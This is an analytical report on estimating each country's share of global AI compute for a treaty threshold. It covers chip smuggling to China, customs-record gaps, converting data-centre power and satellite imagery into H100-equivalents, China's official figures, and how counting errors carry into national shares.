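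Each median is inside the other's interval, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure, and half of Epoch AI's model uses the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and the sales per seller. All three rely on much of the same reporting from 2024. If the CNAS assumption about sales per seller were three times too high, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent part because it draws on the Supermicro indictment, which appeared after the CNAS paper, but it depends on the guess about detection.

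ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is also suspiciously narrow. Its upper bound is about three times its lower bound, while the upper bound of the CNAS interval for 2024 is 46 times the lower. A projection should normally be less certain than the figure it starts from, unless it adds strong new evidence.

### Gaps between two countries' trade records

Mirror statistics compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports. They can reveal smuggling when a trader has a reason to lie to one customs office but not the other. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler there may misdeclare the shipment. The Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by buying the chips, so it can declare them accurately.

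This would produce the gap that Juniewicz found for 2024 and 2025, between $3.8 billion of servers in China's import records and $0.6 billion in Malaysia's export records. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, it would have paid for about 95,000 H100e at $270,000 for eight H100s, or 162,000 at $400,000 for eight B200s. That is between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's figure of 660,000. The share would be smaller if importers declared black-market prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

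The difference is small compared with the trade passing through Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese export data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025. Most of them could have gone into Malaysian data centres. Searching for individual shipments finds even less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap.

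Nanos and colleagues report a much larger discrepancy for Taiwan. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. They acknowledge that servers traveling through Malaysia widen the gap, because China records a server's country of origin while Taiwan records the country it was shipped to. The ratio is also high partly because Taiwan ships little directly to China. The discrepancy shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but many of them could be ordinary servers, which fall under the same customs code as AI servers and are legal to sell in China.

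The same difference could explain part of the Malaysian gap, if factories in Malaysia built ordinary servers and sold them to China through Hong Kong. It could explain the whole gap only if Malaysia sent $3.2 billion of such servers through other places, which should be visible in its exports to those places. Smaller differences arise because a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, and because import values usually include freight and insurance.

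Unit prices are better evidence of AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, more than the American average. If an ordinary server costs $7,500 and an AI server $400,000, at least 87% of the units must have been AI servers to average $350,000. Traders could also have declared a few $3 million racks of 72 chips as single units among many ordinary servers. With one rack for every seven ordinary servers, the average would be about $380,000, but AI hardware would still make up 98% of the value.

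Some of the AI hardware China imported in 2026 was legal, because several companies received licensed H200s. At roughly the price of H100 servers, 50,000 H200s would be worth $1.7 billion. China would probably record them as coming from Taiwan whatever route they took. Licensed chips also have little reason to go through Malaysia or Indonesia, because an American laboratory has to test them first, so the unit prices for those two countries are hard to explain without smuggling.

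Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade they consider suspicious at about $11 billion or more in 2026, but they describe only "many" of the shipments as direct imports into China. At the server prices used above, $11 billion would buy between 330,000 and 560,000 H100e.

They also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If this figure is the power of whole facilities, it is enough for about 1.1 million H100s, or about 1.4 million H100e if the chips were as efficient as OpenAI's were at the end of 2025. If it is the power of the chips alone, it is enough for more than twice as many H100s. For comparison, adding 11 more months at the 2025 rate to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.1 million H100e by the end of November 2026.

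This agreement is more meaningful than the one with ChinaTalk, because SemiAnalysis tracks the supply chain and compares chip shipments with the data centres that companies report outside China. But much of its data is private, and it sells the detailed version to subscribers, so other governments couldn't check the figure. Its method also counts chips in warehouses or unreported facilities as missing.

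Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e to an estimate of China's compute can count some chips twice. An estimate based on Chinese import records, for example, already includes smuggled servers if importers declare them accurately. The addition makes more sense for a dataset that leaves smuggled chips out, such as Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is a rare case where someone compared import records with an on-site count. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells, or about 111,000 H100e.

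The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Some could have been in transit, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. If Nvidia finished counting before November 2025, chips that arrived afterwards would look missing too. Nvidia sometimes counts each Blackwell as two GPUs, so the figures are comparable only if both use the same definition.

American officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* reports that Nvidia later stopped selling to Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its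 investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which in practice cuts them off from American technology. In the rule, Commerce cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any occurred, according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

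On 1 December two House committees questioned Jensen Huang for 12 hours. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. It adds that he no longer denied that smuggling happens, although in 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In his prepared statement, quoted in Curi's *Willful blindness* (2026), he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

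Two days later, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records could eventually show which chips Megaspeed bought. None of these accounts gives a new figure for how many chips are missing.

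Senators also objected to Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those rentals count toward China's total only if chips are counted by who uses them, in which case the total could include many of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found.

The outcome of the criminal investigation could change the estimate of all smuggling by more than the number of chips in dispute, because the simplified calculation with a 25% detection rate counts each confirmed chip as four. If investigators found all 50,000 chips in Southeast Asia, the diversion estimate would fall from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000. If they proved that all 50,000 had reached China, it would rise to about 880,000. Epoch AI might then raise its detection rate because such a large case had been detected, which would offset part of the increase.

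## Checking the count against data centres, satellite images and electricity use

Sales and customs records track AI chips only until they are delivered. To run, the chips need a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, all of which are harder to hide than a server in a crate. An estimator can use these to work out how many chips a country could be running, then compare that with the count from sales. If customs records show 100,000 H100e in a country whose data centres could power only half as many, either the records are wrong or many of the chips are in storage.

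### From megawatts to H100e

Owners and utilities usually give a data centre's size in megawatts. Converting this to compute starts with the rated power of one chip, which is 700 watts for an H100. The rest of the server and the network around it need about as much again. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) multiply the chip's rating by 2.03, based on the specifications of Nvidia's own H100 server. Each H100 therefore needs about 1.42 kilowatts of IT power, the industry's term for the power that reaches the computing equipment.

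To cover cooling and power-supply losses at peak demand, Epoch AI adds a further 20% for the largest cloud companies and 40% for other owners. That brings the total to between 1.7 and 2.0 kilowatts per H100, somewhat more than the rule of thumb of twice the chip's own power draw.

The last step is utilisation. A meter records what a site consumes, and data centres rarely run at full power. Epoch AI puts the average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity. The whole conversion is then

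$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{average draw}}{\text{utilisation} \times \text{cooling overhead} \times \text{IT power per chip}} \times \text{H100e per chip}$$

Suppose a site draws 50 megawatts on average. Its capacity is then between 63 and 83 megawatts, of which 45 to 69 is IT power. If all the chips are H100s, it has between 31,000 and 49,000 of them.

The type of chip matters far more than cooling or utilisation. In the table, the IT power for each Nvidia chip is its rated power times 2.03, except for the B200, which uses Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74 for Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The Ascend figures are averages from Epoch AI's estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger, which includes a few older chips.

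| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 0.81 kW | 0.15 | 185 |
| Nvidia A100 (the H100's predecessor) | 0.81 kW | 0.32 | 390 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 0.72 | 480 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.42 kW | 1 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.09 kW | 2.5 | 1,200 |

The site drawing 50 megawatts would hold at most 13,000 H100e if it ran on H20s, and at least 53,000 if it ran on B200s.

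Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the company links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system that is almost twice as fast as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells, although each Ascend is only a third as fast as a Blackwell. This is reasonable if electricity is plentiful, but it means that China's share of electricity use overstates its share of compute. If the United States had 800 megawatts of B200s and China had 200 megawatts of Ascend 910Cs, China would have 20% of their combined power but 9% of their combined compute.

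The compute per megawatt at one site can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts. That is 840 per megawatt, which is low because many of its TPUs are old. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the site to hold 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts, so its power would grow by two-thirds and its compute more than fourfold.

Comparing a site's power with its chip count can still expose an implausible claim. Sesterce, a cloud company, announced a 250-megawatt data centre in southern France with 200,000 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. That is too little for the Nvidia Blackwell chips the site would probably use. Epoch AI trusted the power figure and entered 120,000 chips in its list of AI supercomputers instead.

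### What national electricity figures include

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. It puts 45% of that in the United States, 25% in China and about 15% in Europe. Treating these as shares of AI compute would make China's share two and a half times the 10% that Epoch AI estimates from customs records.

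Slower Chinese chips explain part of the difference, but the main reason is that most data centres run websites, store files and process payments. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needs of the AI chips Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 at just over 10 gigawatts.

The agency estimates how much electricity goes to accelerated servers, most of which run AI. The 2024 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from which Pilz and colleagues took their cooling overheads, makes a similar estimate for the United States. Both estimates come from models of server shipments, so they can't independently check a count of shipments.

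The European Union requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use each year, a threshold low enough to include a room with 350 H100s. But the reports don't list AI chips separately, and only totals are public. China publishes electricity use by industry, but the closest category combines telecoms, software and internet services.

Subtracting non-AI computing from a national total doesn't work well either. China's 25% comes to about 12 gigawatts. An error of a tenth of that in estimating its non-AI use would be equivalent to around 600,000 H100e at the efficiency of Huawei's chips. National generation figures are even less sensitive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that 30 gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's power supply, so a secret one-gigawatt site would use less than 0.1%.

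Local utilities are more helpful to an estimator when they publish how much power they supply to a data centre, but most of the world's utilities don't. In May 2025, Memphis's utility said that it was supplying 150 megawatts to xAI's Colossus data centre and that the company had asked for another 150.

### Adding up the known sites

Another approach is to list every publicly known AI data centre and add up the chips by country. Pilz and colleagues did this for about 500 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025. They searched news and company announcements country by country, and two Chinese-speaking analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest system at the time it opened. By March 2025 the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance and China about 15%.

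The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Low coverage does no harm to a share if it is equally low everywhere. If *s* is the American share in the dataset and *c* is the fraction of real capacity that the dataset includes, the true share *S* follows from

$$\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{c_{\text{others}}}{c_{\text{US}}}$$

Only the ratio between the two coverage rates matters. The table applies the formula to a measured share of 75%.

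| Coverage of US systems | Coverage of all others | True US share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 86% |
| 15% | 15% | 75% |
| 15% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% |

All four cases are compatible with overall coverage of 10 to 20%, so based on coverage alone, the American share could be anywhere from 60 to 86%.

Coverage varies between companies. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Google says little about where it installs its TPUs, so many of them are missing, which lowers the American share. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, which raises the measured share of countries where the state owns more of the hardware. In 2022, Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers. In the dataset, China's share rises from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022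 and then falls to 15%. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

The result also depends on the unit. The American and Chinese shares of 75% and 15% are for 16-bit arithmetic. Measured in H100e, the dataset has 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. If the remaining countries have about 45,000, roughly their proportion at 16 bits, the American share is 81% and the Chinese share 10%. The same list of machines would therefore meet an 80% threshold in H100e but not in 16-bit arithmetic. The totals are also small enough that a single unlisted Chinese system of 100,000 H100e would raise China's share from 10% to 18% and lower the American share from 81% to 74%.

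Pilz and colleagues still consider the national shares fairly robust because they checked them against other data. The explorer based on customs records came out a year and a half later, uses a different method, and gives 72% and 10%. That is decent support for saying "about three-quarters". The Carnegie Endowment's figure of almost three-quarters adds less support than it seems to, because it matches Epoch AI's version of this dataset for the same month and probably comes from it.

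### China's official figures

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS, or billion billion operations per second). *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports an official target of 300 EFLOPS for all national computing capacity in 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. In 2023 China had 633 large data centres, but only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the government's term for those that specialise in AI.

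The government's target of 300 EFLOPS could equal about 4.5 million H100s or about 600,000, depending on the number format used to measure their speed. An H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, which gives the higher count, and about 495 trillion in a shortened format that AI programs often use instead, which gives the lower one. A treaty body would need to know which chips the government counted and at which speeds.

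The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also reports intelligent computing capacity separately, at 16-bit precision, which is much easier to convert to H100e. Its mid-2025 figure was 788 EFLOPS, or about 800,000 H100e. The world had about 12 million H100e at that point, working back from 20 million at the end of the year, so the ministry's figure implies a Chinese share of around 7%. This is closer to the share in Epoch AI's ownership data (just over 5%) than to the 10% from customs records. One possible reason is that the ministry doesn't count smuggled chips, or chips that companies keep for their own use.

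A Chinese research academy under the ministry estimated that China had 33% of the world's computing power in 2022, just behind the United States. The estimate included ordinary servers, of which China has many. A Chinese negotiator could quote either 33% or 7% with official backing, depending on whether Beijing wanted to look strong or to keep its obligations small.

### Estimating power from above

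Satellite images don't depend on what an owner or a government chooses to publish. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most have rows of large fans on the roof or beside the building. They also have lines of backup generators and usually a substation, the yard where high-voltage power arrives. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that an analyst can identify most of these features at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, though the small fans on air-cooled units require 30 centimetres or better.

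Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that uses a unit's type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI multiplies this figure by the number of units to get the building's cooling capacity, then divides by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies to get the IT power.

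At one building of Google's Omaha site, for example, images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most results are less exact. In theory, the same equipment could remove twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how the owner runs it. Where Epoch AI has another figure for comparison, its estimates fall between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. Its analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140 megawatts.

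The model can also be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled units at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size.

Other evidence can reveal such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and uses 147. At Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, a company filing implied at least 830 megawatts of server power in June 2026. Epoch AI calculated 850 from the cooling equipment and 900 from the gas turbines.

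Five months earlier, images of the same site had shown only 350 megawatts of cooling, contradicting its owner's claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar discrepancy in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A treaty that counted planned capacity would be vulnerable to inaccurate announcements like these.

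Epoch AI's public database began with 13 American sites in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September the database had 86 sites holding an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Adding 13 sites raised the share by only two points because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

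The interval for coverage is too wide to get a useful world total from the sites alone. Dividing the compute found by 79% instead of 46% gives a total 42% lower, and dividing it by 30% gives one 53% higher. The count from chip sales is probably accurate to within 20%. The sites don't give national shares either, because most of them are in the United States. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to compensate, which makes the list more balanced but its coverage harder to compare between countries.

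The database is better at setting a minimum. Suppose the world total from sales is 40 million H100e, and images reveal 9 million in countries outside the treaty. The members then have at most 31 million, or 77.5%, so they haven't met an 80% threshold, however many sites remain undiscovered. Images can't similarly show that the threshold has been met, because non-members might have chips that nobody has found.

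### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public study of a Chinese site. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Their size doesn't show whether they all do the same work, but those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably contain ordinary servers. Cottier and Bye excluded them, leaving four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

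They then had to decide which of the four buildings were running. In some images the fans have coloured ghosts around them, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and cars were parked outside one of the buildings. By August 2026 three buildings showed such signs. A local government notice indicated that the fourth was finished in September, and Epoch AI allows three more months for installing the servers.

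A running building may still be partly empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity of the three buildings by 76%, which gives 170 megawatts. The 76% is the share of server racks in use across the Horinger district, and it comes from a published report, not from the satellite images. Without this correction, the estimate would have been almost a third higher.

To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

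The Huawei site at Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. But its 170 megawatts of power are about 20% of what Colossus 2 had in June, so comparing the sites by power would overstate Horinger's relative compute almost threefold.

The gap in efficiency may also widen. Epoch AI expects another building to open at Horinger in 2028 with 76,000 of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950. It rates each chip at about half an H100. The building would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, Huawei's newer chips would therefore do less work per watt than its current ones.

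The Horinger study has two weaknesses as a check on China's total. First, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's sales to work out which chips are in the buildings, so it can't show that the sales estimate is right. It can show at most that the figures are compatible, since the site would have used about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. Second, the site is small compared with the national total. The full width of the study's interval, 105,000 H100e, is under 0.3% of the world's compute if the world has 40 million H100e. The error would matter more if the same assumptions about occupancy or chip type were wrong at every Chinese site.

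Cottier and Bye's failure to find many large sites may be more informative. They searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and concluded that only two of the sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If China has 10% of 40 million H100e, it has 4 million. Those two and Horinger together account for roughly 300,000, and the H200s stored in Hong Kong for another 600,000. If no other site is larger than Horinger, the remaining 3.1 million must be spread over at least 38 sites. China has more than enough data centres for that, so the customs-based share could well be right. But confirming it from images would require finding dozens of mid-sized sites, and the public databases still list far fewer.

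### What a roof can hide

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. Epoch AI has since shown that power consumption can be estimated fairly well, but chip type is still hard to determine.

The compute estimate for one of the two sites that rival Horinger depends heavily on which chips it holds. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of IT power and chips that possibly belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Ascend 910Cs and estimates the site's compute at 123,000 H100e. The building would look much the same with other chips, but it would hold only about 41,000 H100e if ByteDance had filled it with H20s, and about 265,000 with smuggled B200s.

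A data centre's owner can replace old chips with new ones without changing anything visible outside, as long as the power and cooling are sufficient. Satellite images are most useful during construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks the hall will have. After that, the only visible signs of activity may be a few cars and the blur of a fan.

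The exteriors of some data centres reveal little about the compute inside. Amazon's standard data centres can each house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, but they have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. Architecture can also make a data centre hard to recognise. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data centre, in the southern province of Guizhou, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. Visitors can recognise it by its permanent hum, which satellites can't detect.

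Smaller sites are the largest gap. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Many are in older buildings or in cities, and share their cooling with non-AI servers. If an AI company rents a third of a 60-megawatt building, the fans on the roof look the same as if it rented the whole building. Only the tenant, the landlord or an inspector inside would know how much space the company uses.

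### Finding a site nobody has declared

Analysts usually read about a data centre before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI learned from a newspaper that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres too. Starting from written reports works in a country with local newspapers and public building permits. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

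How hard a hidden site would be to find depends partly on how much power it needs. A colleague of one of the *AI 2040* contributors estimates that a covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, which is 200,000 H100e if the total is 40 million. Running that much compute would take about 170 megawatts of IT power with B200s, the same as the three buildings at Horinger, or about 420 megawatts with Ascend 910Cs. A single site of that size would have conspicuous cooling equipment. If the B200s were divided among 20 existing buildings, each building would need less than 9 megawatts for them, far below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists considers sites easy to see.

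Governments have better tools than the public, including secret satellites, intercepted communications and informants. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's compute, but other governments couldn't check such an estimate.

Inspectors also need to find more of a country's hidden chips to apply the trigger than to enforce the treaty that follows. Once a ban on secret data centres is in force, finding one is enough to prove a violation. If a state hides its chips at 20 sites and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But the trigger depends on the country's total compute. On average, the same inspectors would find only two of the 20 sites, leaving 90% of the hidden compute out of the estimate of that country's share.

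## Putting an error range on each country's share

Errors in counting chips, assigning them to countries and correcting for smuggling all carry into a country's estimated share. A 20% error can shift that share by four percentage points, but it has almost no effect if it affects every country's total by the same proportion.

### From an error in a count to an error in a share

Write *A* for one country's AI compute and *B* for everyone else's, so that the country's share is *S* = *A*/(*A* + *B*). If the two counts are wrong by small amounts *dA* and *dB*, the share is wrong by

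$$dS = \frac{B\,dA - A\,dB}{(A+B)^2} = S(1-S)\left(\frac{dA}{A} - \frac{dB}{B}\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the difference between the two percentage errors. Epoch AI estimates the United States' share at 72%, which makes *S*(1 − *S*) about 0.2. If the American count is 20% too high and the count for the rest of the world is right, the estimated share is about four percentage points too high.

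The ratio *A*/*B* is safer to use for larger errors. For the United States, it is 72/28, or 2.57. Dividing it by 1.2 to remove a 20% overcount gives 2.14, or a share of 68.2%. Correcting a 20% undercount instead gives a share of 76.3%. The exact errors in the share are therefore 3.8 and 4.3 points, so the formula is good enough for miscounts of this size.

The same 20% error changes an 8.5% share by only 1.6 points, but that is almost a fifth of the share. The four-point error in the American share is about a twentieth of it. Countries with small shares have smaller errors in points but much larger errors relative to their share.

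Chips can also be missing from the count or assigned to the wrong country. The table shows how many percentage points a country's share changes when either error affects 1% of the world's compute.

| Mistake | Share of 72% | Share of 8.5% | Share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed chips in the country | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Missed chips elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Assigned chips to the wrong country | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

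Assigning 1% of the world's chips to the wrong country changes each affected country's share by one percentage point, whatever its size, because the world total stays the same. For the United States, this error is more than three times as large as the error from failing to count the same number of chips at home, while for China the two errors are almost equal.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose Nvidia's real prices were about 10% lower than Epoch AI assumed, so its model counted 10% too few Nvidia chips. If Nvidia supplies 60% of American compute and 70% of everyone else's, the American count is 6% too low and the count for everyone else is 7% too low. The world total is then more than 6% too low, but the American share is wrong by only 0.2 percentage points.

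Errors in chip prices cancel out of national shares only if countries buy similar chips. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so an error in its price affects only the Chinese count. But Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China bought for almost $18 billion have the capacity of only about 220,000 H100s, so a 10% error in the price would change China's share by about 0.1 percentage points.

A miscount of Blackwell chips is more serious, because few of them went to China legally. Nvidia's figures imply more Blackwells and fewer Hoppers than Epoch AI's model does, for a net increase of about 850,000 H100e. If none of that increase is in China, adding it to a world total of 22 million H100e would lower a Chinese share of 8.5% to 8.1%.

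Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns readers about shared errors when they compare two companies' intervals. Suppose country X has 6 million H100e and country Y has 4 million, each give or take 20%. The intervals meet at 4.8 million, which suggests the two might be equal. But if the whole 20% comes from uncertainty about the price of the same chip, both estimates are off by the same proportion, and X always has 1.5 times as much as Y.

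A treaty body should calculate shares inside the simulation. Each run would draw one set of prices and other inputs, use them to work out every country's compute, and divide by that run's world total. The middle 90% of a country's shares across all runs is its error range. Dividing the ends of a country's published compute interval by the ends of the world total's interval would treat an error shared by both as two separate errors.

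### China at the end of 2025

China's share is a good test of the method because smuggling, the largest source of error, changes China's count but not the world total. The table uses 22 million H100e for the world total and 1.2 million for the compute China bought legally or made itself. The smuggling figures are Epoch AI's median and 90% interval.

| Millions of H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
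| Bought legally or made in China | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| Total in China | 1.49 | 1.86 | 2.80 |
| Share of 22 million | 6.8% | 8.5% | 12.7% |

The first two inputs are less precise than they look because both are calculated from rounded figures in the smuggling report. Its 660,000 smuggled H100e are "roughly 3%" of the world's stock, which gives a world total of 22 million. Its publicly alleged cases, almost 300,000 H100e, are about a quarter of China's other compute, which gives 1.2 million for that other compute. The report also calls the 660,000 "roughly a third" of all Chinese compute, which would make the other two-thirds 1.3 million.

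A better check is to add up the component estimates. ChinaTalk puts legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD at 460,000 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The total is 1.17 million, so the 1.2 million figure is about right for these three suppliers.

But ChinaTalk counts nine other Chinese chip makers, which together account for about 200,000 H100e. The largest, Alibaba's chip division T-Head, accounts for about 70,000 of those. Epoch AI's published world total is 20 million for the makers it tracks, and chips from all other designers could add as much as a tenth, which would bring it to 22 million. An estimator should include the smaller makers in both China's count and the world's, or in neither. China has 2.03 million of 22 million with them and 1.83 million of 20 million without them,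 or about 9% either way, slightly more than the 8.5% above.

Using a world total from the wrong month would cause a larger error. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100e. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 17.1 million, probably from a later version of the same database. Most of the increase since January must be newly counted sales, because chipmakers were selling about 4 million H100e a quarter. China's 1.86 million H100e would be 12.4% of the January total but 10.9% of Stanford's.

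A Chinese government figure provides a partial outside check. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS (million billion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that is 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of 20 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the figure is double the industry ministry's for mid-2025, while the world's stock grew by only about two-thirds in those six months. The two official figures may therefore cover different sets of chips.

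### What that range leaves out

The range of 7 to 13% reflects only uncertainty about the amount of smuggling. The world total could also be off by about 15% either way. ChinaTalk's 90% ranges are 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for legal imports and 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e for domestically made chips.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error mostly determines the total. With the 2.03 million figure that includes the smaller makers, the combined range is roughly 7 to 14% around a central estimate of 9%. Smuggling accounts for nearly all of the gap between 9 and 14%, so learning the exact output of every Chinese factory would hardly lower the top of the range.

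A more cautious interval for smuggling, 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e, would raise the top of the range for China's share to about 15%. The interval also depends on what investigators have uncovered. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, which added almost 0.4 percentage points to China's estimated share.

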